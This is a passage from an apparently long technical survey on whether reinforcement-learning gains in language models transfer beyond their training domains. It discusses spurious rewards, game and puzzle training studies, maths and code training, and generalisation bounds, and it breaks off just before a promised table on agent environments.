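Memorised answers are a rival explanation for the gains from spurious rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious training switches Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Other researchers object that the clipping bias is too small to matter. They add that some non-Qwen models also gain, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

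Changing the prompt alone can move the score nearly as much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

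Every claim of transfer therefore needs a control run that uses the same base model and tasks but gives rewards that carry no information. In the Qwen experiment, only the 7.7-point difference between the two runs is evidence that correct rewards taught the model anything. If training on a game raises a maths score, training on the same game with random rewards should raise it much less. The claim is also better supported if it holds in several model families and on tests released after the models. Chandak and colleagues add that the trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, a comparison that requires no extra training.

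Memorisation also complicates the elicitation dispute. A base model that has memorised a test's answers will solve many of the problems if it gets enough attempts, so some of the coverage that Yue and colleagues found in Qwen models may be recall. Recall is unlikely to explain all of it, since they report the same crossover for Llama-3.1-8B.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

A model that learns a sound method may still abandon it on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang studied this with tasks that a model could not have memorised. The model is given an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output. In one example, the function takes the difference between neighbouring digits, and the output is 22. The digits of the input must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. A model can derive such answers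 by writing down the constraint and computing one digit from another. It can also enumerate, guessing whole strings and checking each one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 of these tasks, built from 18 functions that each map several inputs to the same output. On six new functions of similar difficulty, the model scored about 91% and used derivation 85% of the time. It did much worse when Pang and Wang asked for longer strings, or used functions whose output differs in length from the input. Derivation fell below 50% on the three hardest sets of tests, and accuracy on the length-changing functions was only 6%. In most failures, the model went on guessing strings until it ran out of space. (Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 examples.)

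Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal share of tasks based on one-to-one functions, for which only one input is correct. Over three pairs of runs, average accuracy on the length-changing functions rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the use of derivation rose from 48% to 93%. The added tasks resembled the test less than the original ones did, because they required one answer instead of several. They helped because guessing almost never works when only one string is correct, so nearly all the reward goes to derivation. Adding more many-to-one functions did not have this effect. More varied training levels usually improved the game-playing agents' performance on new levels, but in this experiment variety helped only when it changed which strategy was rewarded.

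To find out when the model settles on a strategy, Pang and Wang recorded its internal activations as it wrote. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these whether the solution would use derivation or enumeration. The model tends to use one strategy more than the other on some functions, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the function. As a control, Pang and Wang shuffled the strategy labels among attempts at the same function in the same test set. The classifier still scored 76% on the shuffled labels, while chance would be 50%.

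For the model trained only on many-to-one functions, the classifier beat this control before the model wrote any reasoning. For the model with mixed training, it did so only after the model had worked through the function's code. The narrower training thus seems to have made the model choose a strategy before working through the details of the problem. These results show that the activations contain information about the coming strategy, but not that they cause it.

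Training on a mixture with three one-to-one tasks for every many-to-one task produced even more derivation than the equal mixture but lower accuracy, partly because the model made more errors in its derivations. The main analysis covers a single model of 7 billion parameters, which Pang and Wang chose because the effect was visible in it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, while the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 training steps. It is not known whether stronger models lose their strategies in the same way on problems that are hard for them.

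### Longer chains and fewer recoveries

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) studied habits that transfer from one subject to another. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate a DeepSeek reasoning model's correct solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle. They then trained it on the puzzles by reinforcement learning with a verifier. Neither stage included maths problems. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each.

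The researchers also trained a classifier to label each stretch of a solution as one of nine moves, such as computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) or backtracking. The last two columns give the average number of these moves per solution on OlymMATH-Hard.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hypothesising | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
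| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | about 1.2 | about 0.4 |

Imitation introduced most of the moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the model pursue one approach for longer. Its longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew from 3.2 stretches to 6.6 on average. But hypothesising and backtracking, which help a model recover from a bad start, fell by 95% to 98% on the training puzzles within 20 training steps. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that these moves seldom changed the result once the model's first approach to a puzzle was usually right. The moves would then receive almost no credit under Pang and Wang's formula. They would still have been useful on hard maths problems, where the first approach is often wrong.

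The novelty bonus counteracts this by rewarding unusual correct solutions. It takes the 100 tokens in each solution to which a frozen copy of the model assigns the lowest probability, and averages how surprising they are. It then compares this average with those of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle and adjusts the reward by at most 0.2 in either direction. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so the model can't get the bonus by writing nonsense.

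Thirty-two attempts are too few to show that puzzle training let the model solve problems it could not solve before, which is how Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the rise in pass@32. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem solves it at least once in 32 attempts 28% of the time, and a model with a 5% chance does so 81% of the time. A modest gain in reliability on very hard problems can therefore look like a new ability. Maniparambil and colleagues present their result as an exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern, but Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after a hundred attempts or more.

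The evidence for the novelty bonus is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, but it missed 9 that the ordinary version solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The model trained with the bonus produced 24 correct solutions in 512 attempts on those 16 problems, and only three of the 24 contained the recovery patterns that the bonus was meant to preserve. Scores on two other maths tests also rose, by 3.3 and 6.0 points over the imitation stage. All of these results come from one base model and one family of training algorithms.

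## Language models trained on games and puzzles

In the experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, training on logic puzzles slightly improved a model's olympiad maths. Other groups have trained language models on games with even less mathematics, such as tic-tac-toe, Snake and a three-card version of poker, and report that the models reason better afterwards. The models' exam scores do rise, but the gains are much larger for base models than for models that have already had post-training. Part of the gains probably comes from learning to finish a line of reasoning and present an answer.

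### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play two-player text games against themselves. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (each player bets on one card from a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation (players trade resources such as wood and gold). The models received a reward only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

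A single model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. Throughout training, it won only 50% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. When the researchers trained the model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores rose less than with self-play. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

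A player's seat can give them an advantage, as going first does in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each seat in each game, and subtracts that average from the result to get the credit for a game. If the first player averages +0.3, a win (+1) from that seat earns +0.7 and a loss (−1) earns −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

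Training lasted 400 steps with 128 samples each. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks: six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and an exam covering many subjects (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks, in per cent.

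| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points from self-play. The two models that had already gone through post-training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. A three-card game can teach very little mathematics, which suggests that the training mostly changed how the model used what it had already learned.

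### Practice at presenting an answer

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games. A player choosing moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. Since the model did worse than random play, it probably lost many games by making illegal moves or never stating a move in the required form.

Results on Pig, a dice game not used in training, fit this explanation. The base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6%. An instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues included for comparison, without their game training, also won 97.6%. Because instruction tuning without the games led to a similar win rate, the improvement probably has little to do with skill at dice games.

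*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project that builds on SPIRAL, uses the same answer format for games as for maths problems. In its published prompts for both, the model must reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Every game therefore also gives the model practice at producing an answer that a maths verifier can find.

Learning the answer format can't easily explain all of the gains. Imitating recorded games and playing against fixed opponents should also teach the format, but both produced smaller gains than self-play. The DeepSeek model already solved 90.8% of MATH-500 before the game training, so it had little trouble presenting answers. Self-play still raised seven of its eight scores and left the other unchanged, but the average gain was only 1.4 points.

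Liu and colleagues also looked for habits that the model might have carried from games to maths. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of maths solutions. These percentages are weak evidence of transfer, because splitting a problem into cases is common in maths anyway. A control run would be needed to establish how much the games increased the habit in maths.

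Given the work on spurious rewards, the obvious control is to train on the same games with uninformative rewards. The nearest equivalent in SPIRAL was training against an opponent that moved at random, which made performance collapse. But those rewards were still informative, because better play earns more even against a random opponent. Deciding the winner of each self-play game by coin toss would be a cleaner test.

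The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original paper. On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, the score fell from 50% to 45%, whereas in the original paper it rose from 42.4% to 61.6%.

### Better at algebra than at games

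The most puzzling result comes from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library of over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the library's games, which include sudoku, mazes and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets). The model's accuracy on the library's algebra tasks rose from 23.8% to 45.6%, but its accuracy on a game left out of training rose from zero to only 3.3%.

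The 3.3% figure measures transfer to one new game, not accuracy on the games the model practised. With 50 problems and three training runs, it would amount to five correct answers in 150. The held-out game may have been very hard. Even the strongest models in the library's 2025 evaluation scored below 50% on the games category. However, Stojanovski and colleagues describe performance on games as poor, and the training reward for games levelled off early.

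A model can learn useful formatting from puzzles it rarely solves. In this set-up, a correct answer received a reward of 1.0 and proper formatting added 0.2. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and gets them all wrong, but formats four properly. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so standard GRPO gives the formatted attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A group with four correct and four wrong answers, all properly formatted, would get the same advantages. When a puzzle is too hard for the model, GRPO therefore trains it only in formatting, at full strength, until it formats every attempt properly.

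Two other explanations would involve real reasoning. The model may solve enough of the easier games for training to reward habits such as tracking constraints, which also help in algebra. Some of the games are also close to algebra. In Countdown and the 24 puzzle, both in the library, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the training mix included them, the model was practising arithmetic expressions.

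Several checks could test whether learning to solve games improves a model's algebra. Some of the model's wrong algebra answers before training on games may be right answers in the wrong form, and more lenient marking, or a few solved algebra problems in the prompt, would show how many. Researchers could also train a second copy on the same games with only the formatting reward. Any remaining difference in algebra between the two copies would have to come from learning to solve the games. Leaving out the number games would show whether spatial puzzles alone have the effect, and accuracy on each training game would show whether the model had learned to solve any of them.

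The results give some support to both sides. Training on the games roughly doubled the model's accuracy on the library's cognition tasks, from 11.6% to 24.7%, but raised accuracy on graph problems by only 2.7 points and lowered scores on ARC puzzles (inferring a rule from example grids) from 6.5% to 4.3%. Better formatting alone could explain gains this uneven only if the untrained model lost many more answers to bad formatting on some tasks than on others.

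Stojanovski and colleagues did not test the games-trained model on outside benchmarks, but they did test models trained on the library's maths tasks. Those results give sceptics a further reason to check whether gains from games training transfer. Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH, where the prompt contained no solved examples, but only 0.5 on GSM8K, where it contained eight. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K. Both GSM8K gains are well within the margin of error.

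### What correct rewards add in Snake

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the control that SPIRAL lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on 36,000 samples from each of two visual games. In the Snake task, the model sees a 10-by-10 board with two snakes and names the best and worst next moves. In the rotation task, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for proper formatting. Training consists of separate questions with known answers, so it is more like solving a set of puzzles than playing a game.

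The tests were three visual maths benchmarks, two sets of geometry problems, and CLEVR+, which asks arithmetic questions about pictures of three-dimensional blocks. After training on Snake in different ways, the model had these average scores:

| Training on Snake | Visual maths | Geometry | CLEVR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with random labels | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
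| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning hints | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |

With random labels, the model barely improved on CLEVR+ and did not improve on maths. Correct rewards therefore mattered far more here than in the spurious-reward experiments on maths problems. Imitation training on the same game data made the model much worse at maths and geometry.

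The maths gain was small and depended on the prompt. The model saw no maths problems in training, but its prompts included reasoning hints for Snake written by GPT-4o. These gave mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (horizontal plus vertical steps). Without the hints, training on Snake raised the visual maths average by only 0.3 points. Adding the rotation game brought the visual maths average to 50.6, a total gain of 2.9 points, and the geometry score to 57.1.

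The much larger rise on CLEVR+ isn't specific to games. Xie and colleagues also tested six other models trained from the same base on image-reasoning problems, and these scored between 65.1 and 83.4. Several kinds of training seem to bring out the careful counting these questions need.

The breakdown by topic is better evidence that a game's content matters. On one maths benchmark, the model trained on Snake did better at coordinates and algebraic expressions, while the model trained on rotation did better at angles and lengths. SPIRAL found a similar pattern when models trained on single games played each other at new ones. The tic-tac-toe specialist did best at Snake, the poker specialist at Pig and the negotiation specialist at a game of deception. Better formatting alone would not produce such differences.

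### Giving credit for the reasoning

Because a reward for winning also strengthens habits that are useless outside the game, Feng and colleagues tried to reinforce mainly the reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. They used the same base model and games as SPIRAL, but had GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning in two ways. The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. "King usually wins, so bet" scores low, and listing the cases and comparing their expected values scores high. The second score, ψ, runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. If A is SPIRAL's credit for the result, the new credit is

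A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

Suppose A is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and ψ is zero. A game played through abstract reasoning then scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while a game played through card lore scores zero either way. The first term therefore makes abstract reasoning more common only if it tends to win. The second term rewards developing the reasoning well, whether the model wins or loses.

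Stratagem averaged 43.3 on SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, compared with 37.5 for the team's own run of SPIRAL and 40.8 for a version without ψ. The original SPIRAL paper reports 44.5 from the same base model and games, so the comparison may overstate Stratagem's gain because the team's SPIRAL run went badly. The most dramatic gain, from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, is three extra problems out of 30. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Stratagem scored 77.9% and the SPIRAL run 77.4%, both up from 67.9%, so scoring the reasoning added almost nothing there.

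Two other AI models mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores, and five human raters found Stratagem's reasoning more abstract than SPIRAL's (4.06 against 3.24 on a scale of 1 to 5). The scores therefore probably measure a real property of the text, but this doesn't show that the property causes the transfer. Feng and colleagues could test that by shuffling the scores among games and training again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, get more detailed credit from a program that can already solve the game. For any position s, the solver calculates N(s), the smallest number of moves still needed to win. The credit for a move is

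N(before) − N(after)

In Sokoban, CAST scores each move by how much closer it brings the puzzle to a solution. If a position is 12 moves from the solution, a move that leaves 11 scores +1 and a move that leaves 12 scores 0. A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable, as pushing a box into a corner can, scores −12. A logarithm-like function (asinh) then shrinks extreme scores, turning +1 into about 0.9 and −12 into about −3.2. CAST rescales the results and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage, so the model can learn from the good moves in a game it lost.

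Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car. On all three, including on levels harder than those it had trained on, the model did better than copies trained using only the final result. They also report transfer, without further training, to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to *GLYPHBENCH* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study lmgame-Bench found that reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on WebShop, planning problems and other games.

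Sokoban, household chores and shopping share a routine: the model reads a description of the situation, reasons, takes one action and reads the result. The tasks otherwise look very different, so transfer from Sokoban to chores or shopping seems further than transfer from one puzzle to another. A model that has practised the routine thousands of times should make fewer invalid moves and lose track of its goal less often, even if it has learned nothing about shops. That would be useful, since much practical work for AI agents follows the same routine.

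### Games compared with maths and code

Showing that games are a better source of training than maths requires a comparison in which only the source differs. Xie and colleagues compared their game-trained model with MM-Eureka, which a separate project had trained on maths problems from the same base model. The two were nearly level on visual maths, at 50.6 and 50.1. The game-trained model was 28.7 points ahead on geometry, but MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry sets, where the base model scored 45.6% without further training. That drop looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a loss of geometrical knowledge.

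Creus Castanyer and colleagues created GlyphBench, a suite of over 360 tasks from puzzles, arcade games and older reinforcement learning benchmarks, all presented as grids of text symbols. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates, with 1,024 episodes per update. The trained model scored 63.48% on problems from Reasoning Gym, higher than the untrained model and versions trained on maths and on code.

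Using Reasoning Gym as the test probably favours training on games, because many of its tasks involve grids of text, including mazes, sudoku, rotating a matrix and finding the largest island on a map. Practice at reading grids should help directly with these tasks, and maths and code training offer little of it. The result is good evidence that games prepare a model for puzzles better than exam maths does, but a test made of word problems might well rank the training sources differently.

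Training settings could also affect how games, maths and code rank as training sources. In GlyphBench's easiest version of Snake, increasing the learning rate (the size of each update) fivefold raised the final score from 0.587 to 0.900 when the model learned from small groups of attempts. Doubling that higher rate made training collapse. A fair comparison therefore needs suitable settings for each source.

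### New games and correlated scores

Transfer between games is easier to find than transfer from games to exams, but it's uneven. Xie and colleagues tested their Snake and rotation model on seven Atari games. It scored 2,251 points in total, which they describe as nearly double the base model's 1,253. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points because it awards points in larger amounts than the other games. The model improved at five games, stayed the same at Pong and fell from 9 points to 0 at Breakout.

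SPIRAL's model trained on all three of its training games won an average of 72% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash at three games it had not trained on, up from 19% for the base model. The instruction-tuned model without game training won 66%, so most of the gain did not require game training. Stratagem's version of the same test had only ten matches per game, and its model won two more matches at Snake than SPIRAL's.

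SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent, built on a Gemini model, that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. Its training included recordings of human play. DeepMind tested it in games absent from this training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and reported that it completed more tasks there than its predecessor. Some of that success may come from Gemini's pretraining, since the web contains a lot of writing about Minecraft. The result suggests that SIMA 2 can play unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show whether playing games improved the model's reasoning elsewhere.

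A model's score in a game can depend as much on how the game is presented as on the model's skill at playing it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a survival game. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw pictures, and 0.3% when it read the game's original text descriptions. A model that improves at an unseen game after training may therefore have become better at reading the game's format.

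Game2Real-Bench compared different models and found that those with high scores on games also tend to have high scores on real-world tasks. But when the prompt included a solved example from a game, accuracy on the real-world tasks fell by 1.34 points on average.

A correlation between models' scores on games and on other tasks doesn't show transfer, because it doesn't measure how training on games changes a model. Larger models with more and better training tend to do better at everything, so the scores can correlate without any transfer. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on games, and 30%, 50% and 70% on office tasks, a perfect correlation. If game training then raises the weakest model from 20% to 60% on games, its office score might rise to 70%, stay at 30% or fall, and we can't predict which from the original scores. Game scores may still be an easy way to predict which of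 several models will be most useful, as long as developers haven't trained some of them specifically on the games.

The test with a solved example is closer to an intervention because it changes the prompt given to the same model. But the example does not change the model's parameters, and it may simply distract the model. The small loss in performance counts against the idea that a model can readily apply a game solution to practical work, but it is little evidence of what thousands of training updates would do.

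### How far the gains have travelled

The table orders the results by how much the target resembles games. Scores are averages where a target includes several tests.

| Target | Study | Trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out game | Stojanovski and colleagues | Games in a puzzle library | 0% to 3.3% |
| Three new text games | Liu and colleagues | Three text games | 19% to 72% of matches won |
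| Seven Atari games | Xie and colleagues | Snake and rotation | Higher in five, lower in one |
| Puzzles in Reasoning Gym | Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 100 grid-based tasks | 63.5%, ahead of maths and code training |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | Wang and colleagues | Three solvable puzzles | Positive transfer reported |
| Generated algebra problems | Stojanovski and colleagues | Games in a puzzle library | 23.8% to 45.6% |
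| Three visual maths benchmarks | Xie and colleagues | Snake and rotation | 47.7% to 50.6% |
| Eight maths, science and general exams | Liu and colleagues | Three text games | 34.0% to 44.5% from a base model; 60.4% to 61.8% from a reasoning model |
| The same eight exams | Feng and colleagues | Three text games | 33.1% to 43.3% from a base model |

None of these studies measured open-ended work. In all nine rows, the target is a game or a benchmark that a program can score. The closest to paid work is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems on which Creus Castanyer and colleagues also evaluated their models. That evaluation is not in the table, and it too uses a test suite to decide whether a solution is correct.

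## From maths, code and tool-use training to unfamiliar tasks

Developers train language models far more on maths, code and tool use (such as operating a search engine, a terminal or an office program) than on games. These tasks are closer to paid work than games are, but the gains still transfer mostly to tasks with a similar form. For example, a model that has practised easy orders in a simulated web shop gets much better at hard orders there but barely improves at answering questions with a search engine.

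### Between subject areas

In the survey of 18 models by Hu and colleagues, the average gain inside the training domain and the average loss outside it hide a lot of disorder. Twelve of the models got worse outside their domain, and eight got worse inside it. Three of the 18 came from one method, Absolute Zero, which trains on code. Their scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model size | On code | On everything else |
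|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

Swings of more than 20 points in opposite directions are hard to explain by reasoning ability alone. Some of the difference may come from whether each model still answered in a format the tests accept.

The team's controlled experiment removes much of this noise. Its three copies started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. None of them improved by a statistically significant amount outside its training domain. The copy trained on maths gained 3.1 points on maths and lost 1.8 elsewhere, a figure that combines an improvement on code with a clear decline on questions about law, medicine and finance. Transfer from code to maths was weaker than from maths to code.

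Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two subjects call for the same pattern of reasoning and can vanish otherwise. Maths training with a second algorithm gave nearly the same result, raising the maths score by 4.0 points and lowering the score outside maths by 1.3. When the starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the maths score rose by 6.5 points and the score outside maths also rose, by 1.4. The gap between the two changes was about five points in both cases, even though the score outside maths fell in only one. The gap widened during training and levelled off after about one pass through the data.

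The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions fits the explanation less well. It got significantly better at maths but significantly worse at knowledge-heavy tests, its own domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. But questions about medical abstracts, legal clauses and tables of figures have little in common except that they aren't maths or code, so training on one mixture may be poor practice for another.

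Transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at maths. Only some had also improved at other reasoning tasks and at ordinary tasks such as following instructions. Models trained by reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by imitation often lost some of theirs.

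### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on maths with a verifier differs from training on conversation with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, which was not given an answer key.

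The last two columns, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, show how often another language model, acting as judge, prefers the model's response to a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
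| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths and code scores rose by similar amounts in every run. The model trained only on chat requests, with no answer key, came within a point of the maths-trained model on both tests. It did worse on the hardest problems, scoring 11.7% on three years of AIME, compared with 14.3% for the maths-trained model. Conversation scores depended on both the prompts and the source of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were maths problems and 12.7 when they were web questions, and chat prompts raised the score further. Responses to a maths problem can differ in little except the answer, so a model learns less from the reward model on those prompts.

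More verifiable data did not close the gap. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model, using a verifier and 46 times as many web questions. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

The gains barely depend on the reward, as in the spurious-reward experiments on Qwen models, but Yin and colleagues' main comparison has no run with random rewards. When they checked for a formatting effect on MATH-500, only 1.8% of the base model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. That rules out better formatting as the main cause on this test, but almost any training might still have brought out reasoning the model already had. The same formatting check is needed for HumanEval, where scores rose by 20 to 26 points in every run, although the maths and web prompts contained almost no programming.

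The results also concern open-ended conversation, which is narrower than open-ended work. A chat request states what the user wants, and a judge can compare two responses at once. The study does show that a verifier improves conversation less than a reward model does, even when both improve maths equally.

### Transfer in a paper on guarantees

A generalisation bound is a guaranteed minimum for how well a model will do on problems it has not seen. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived such guarantees for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in maths, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries in the language SQL. For a reward of 0 or 1, their main theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

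true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the number of bits needed to write down what training changed in the model. The guarantee works because a short description can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. If few different updates are possible, none of them is likely to do well on so many problems by luck.

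Ordinary training changes far too many parameters for this to give a useful number. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a normal model first, then trained a student to imitate it. The student had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For maths, the whole update came to 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 problems, 64 answers per problem and δ at 0.05, the formula subtracts 8.6 points from the measured accuracy. The team measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training problems, which subtracts another 2.2 points. The guaranteed minimum for maths is about 11 points below the student's measured score but still above the base model's accuracy.

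Across the four domains, the students reached 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated. This is relevant to the dispute over elicitation because less than a kilobyte can't hold much new mathematics, so most of what a student used was probably already in the base model.

The theorem covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. For any other domain, Zhu and colleagues need test questions with answers from that domain. The terms with C then drop out of the formula, which subtracts only about 2.4 points when there are 4,096 questions. The cross-domain "bounds" are therefore ordinary test results with a safety margin. They measure how well each student did in a second domain and can't predict how it would do in a third.

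The bound is above the base model's accuracy in nine of the 12 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. Maths was the best training domain, and the maths student's bound on general knowledge is 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, the largest improvement of any pair. The worst pair was training on SQL and testing on maths, where the bound is 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. The measured loss there is less than 2 points, because the bound includes a safety margin. Zhu and colleagues infer that mathematical reasoning is broadly useful, and that other subjects don't teach the symbolic precision that maths requires.

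Answer formats may explain part of the pattern more simply. The maths and general-knowledge tasks both require the final answer in a box, and an unboxed answer to a general-knowledge question counts as wrong. The SQL task uses a different marker and lets the model query the database before it answers. No student from another domain reached 13% on SQL. The large gain from maths to general knowledge also contrasts with Hu and colleagues' result, although Zhu and Kang worked on both papers. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from practice at presenting answers. Accepting unboxed answers when marking the base model on general knowledge would show how much of the 25.9-point gain comes from formatting.

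### Between agent environments

Agents act over many steps, so they have more to learn from one environment and more chances to fail in the next. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. WebShop simulates a shop, and ALFWorld simulates a household. In SearchQA the agent answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it works out how to make Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it follows simple instructions in a grid of rooms.

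Training on easy tasks transferred very well to hard tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4. The agents also needed fewer turns. In BabyAI, the smaller model's average fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 after training on easy tasks.

Across environments the gains were much smaller. The table gives the change in the 7-billion-parameter model's score, in points, after training in one environment.

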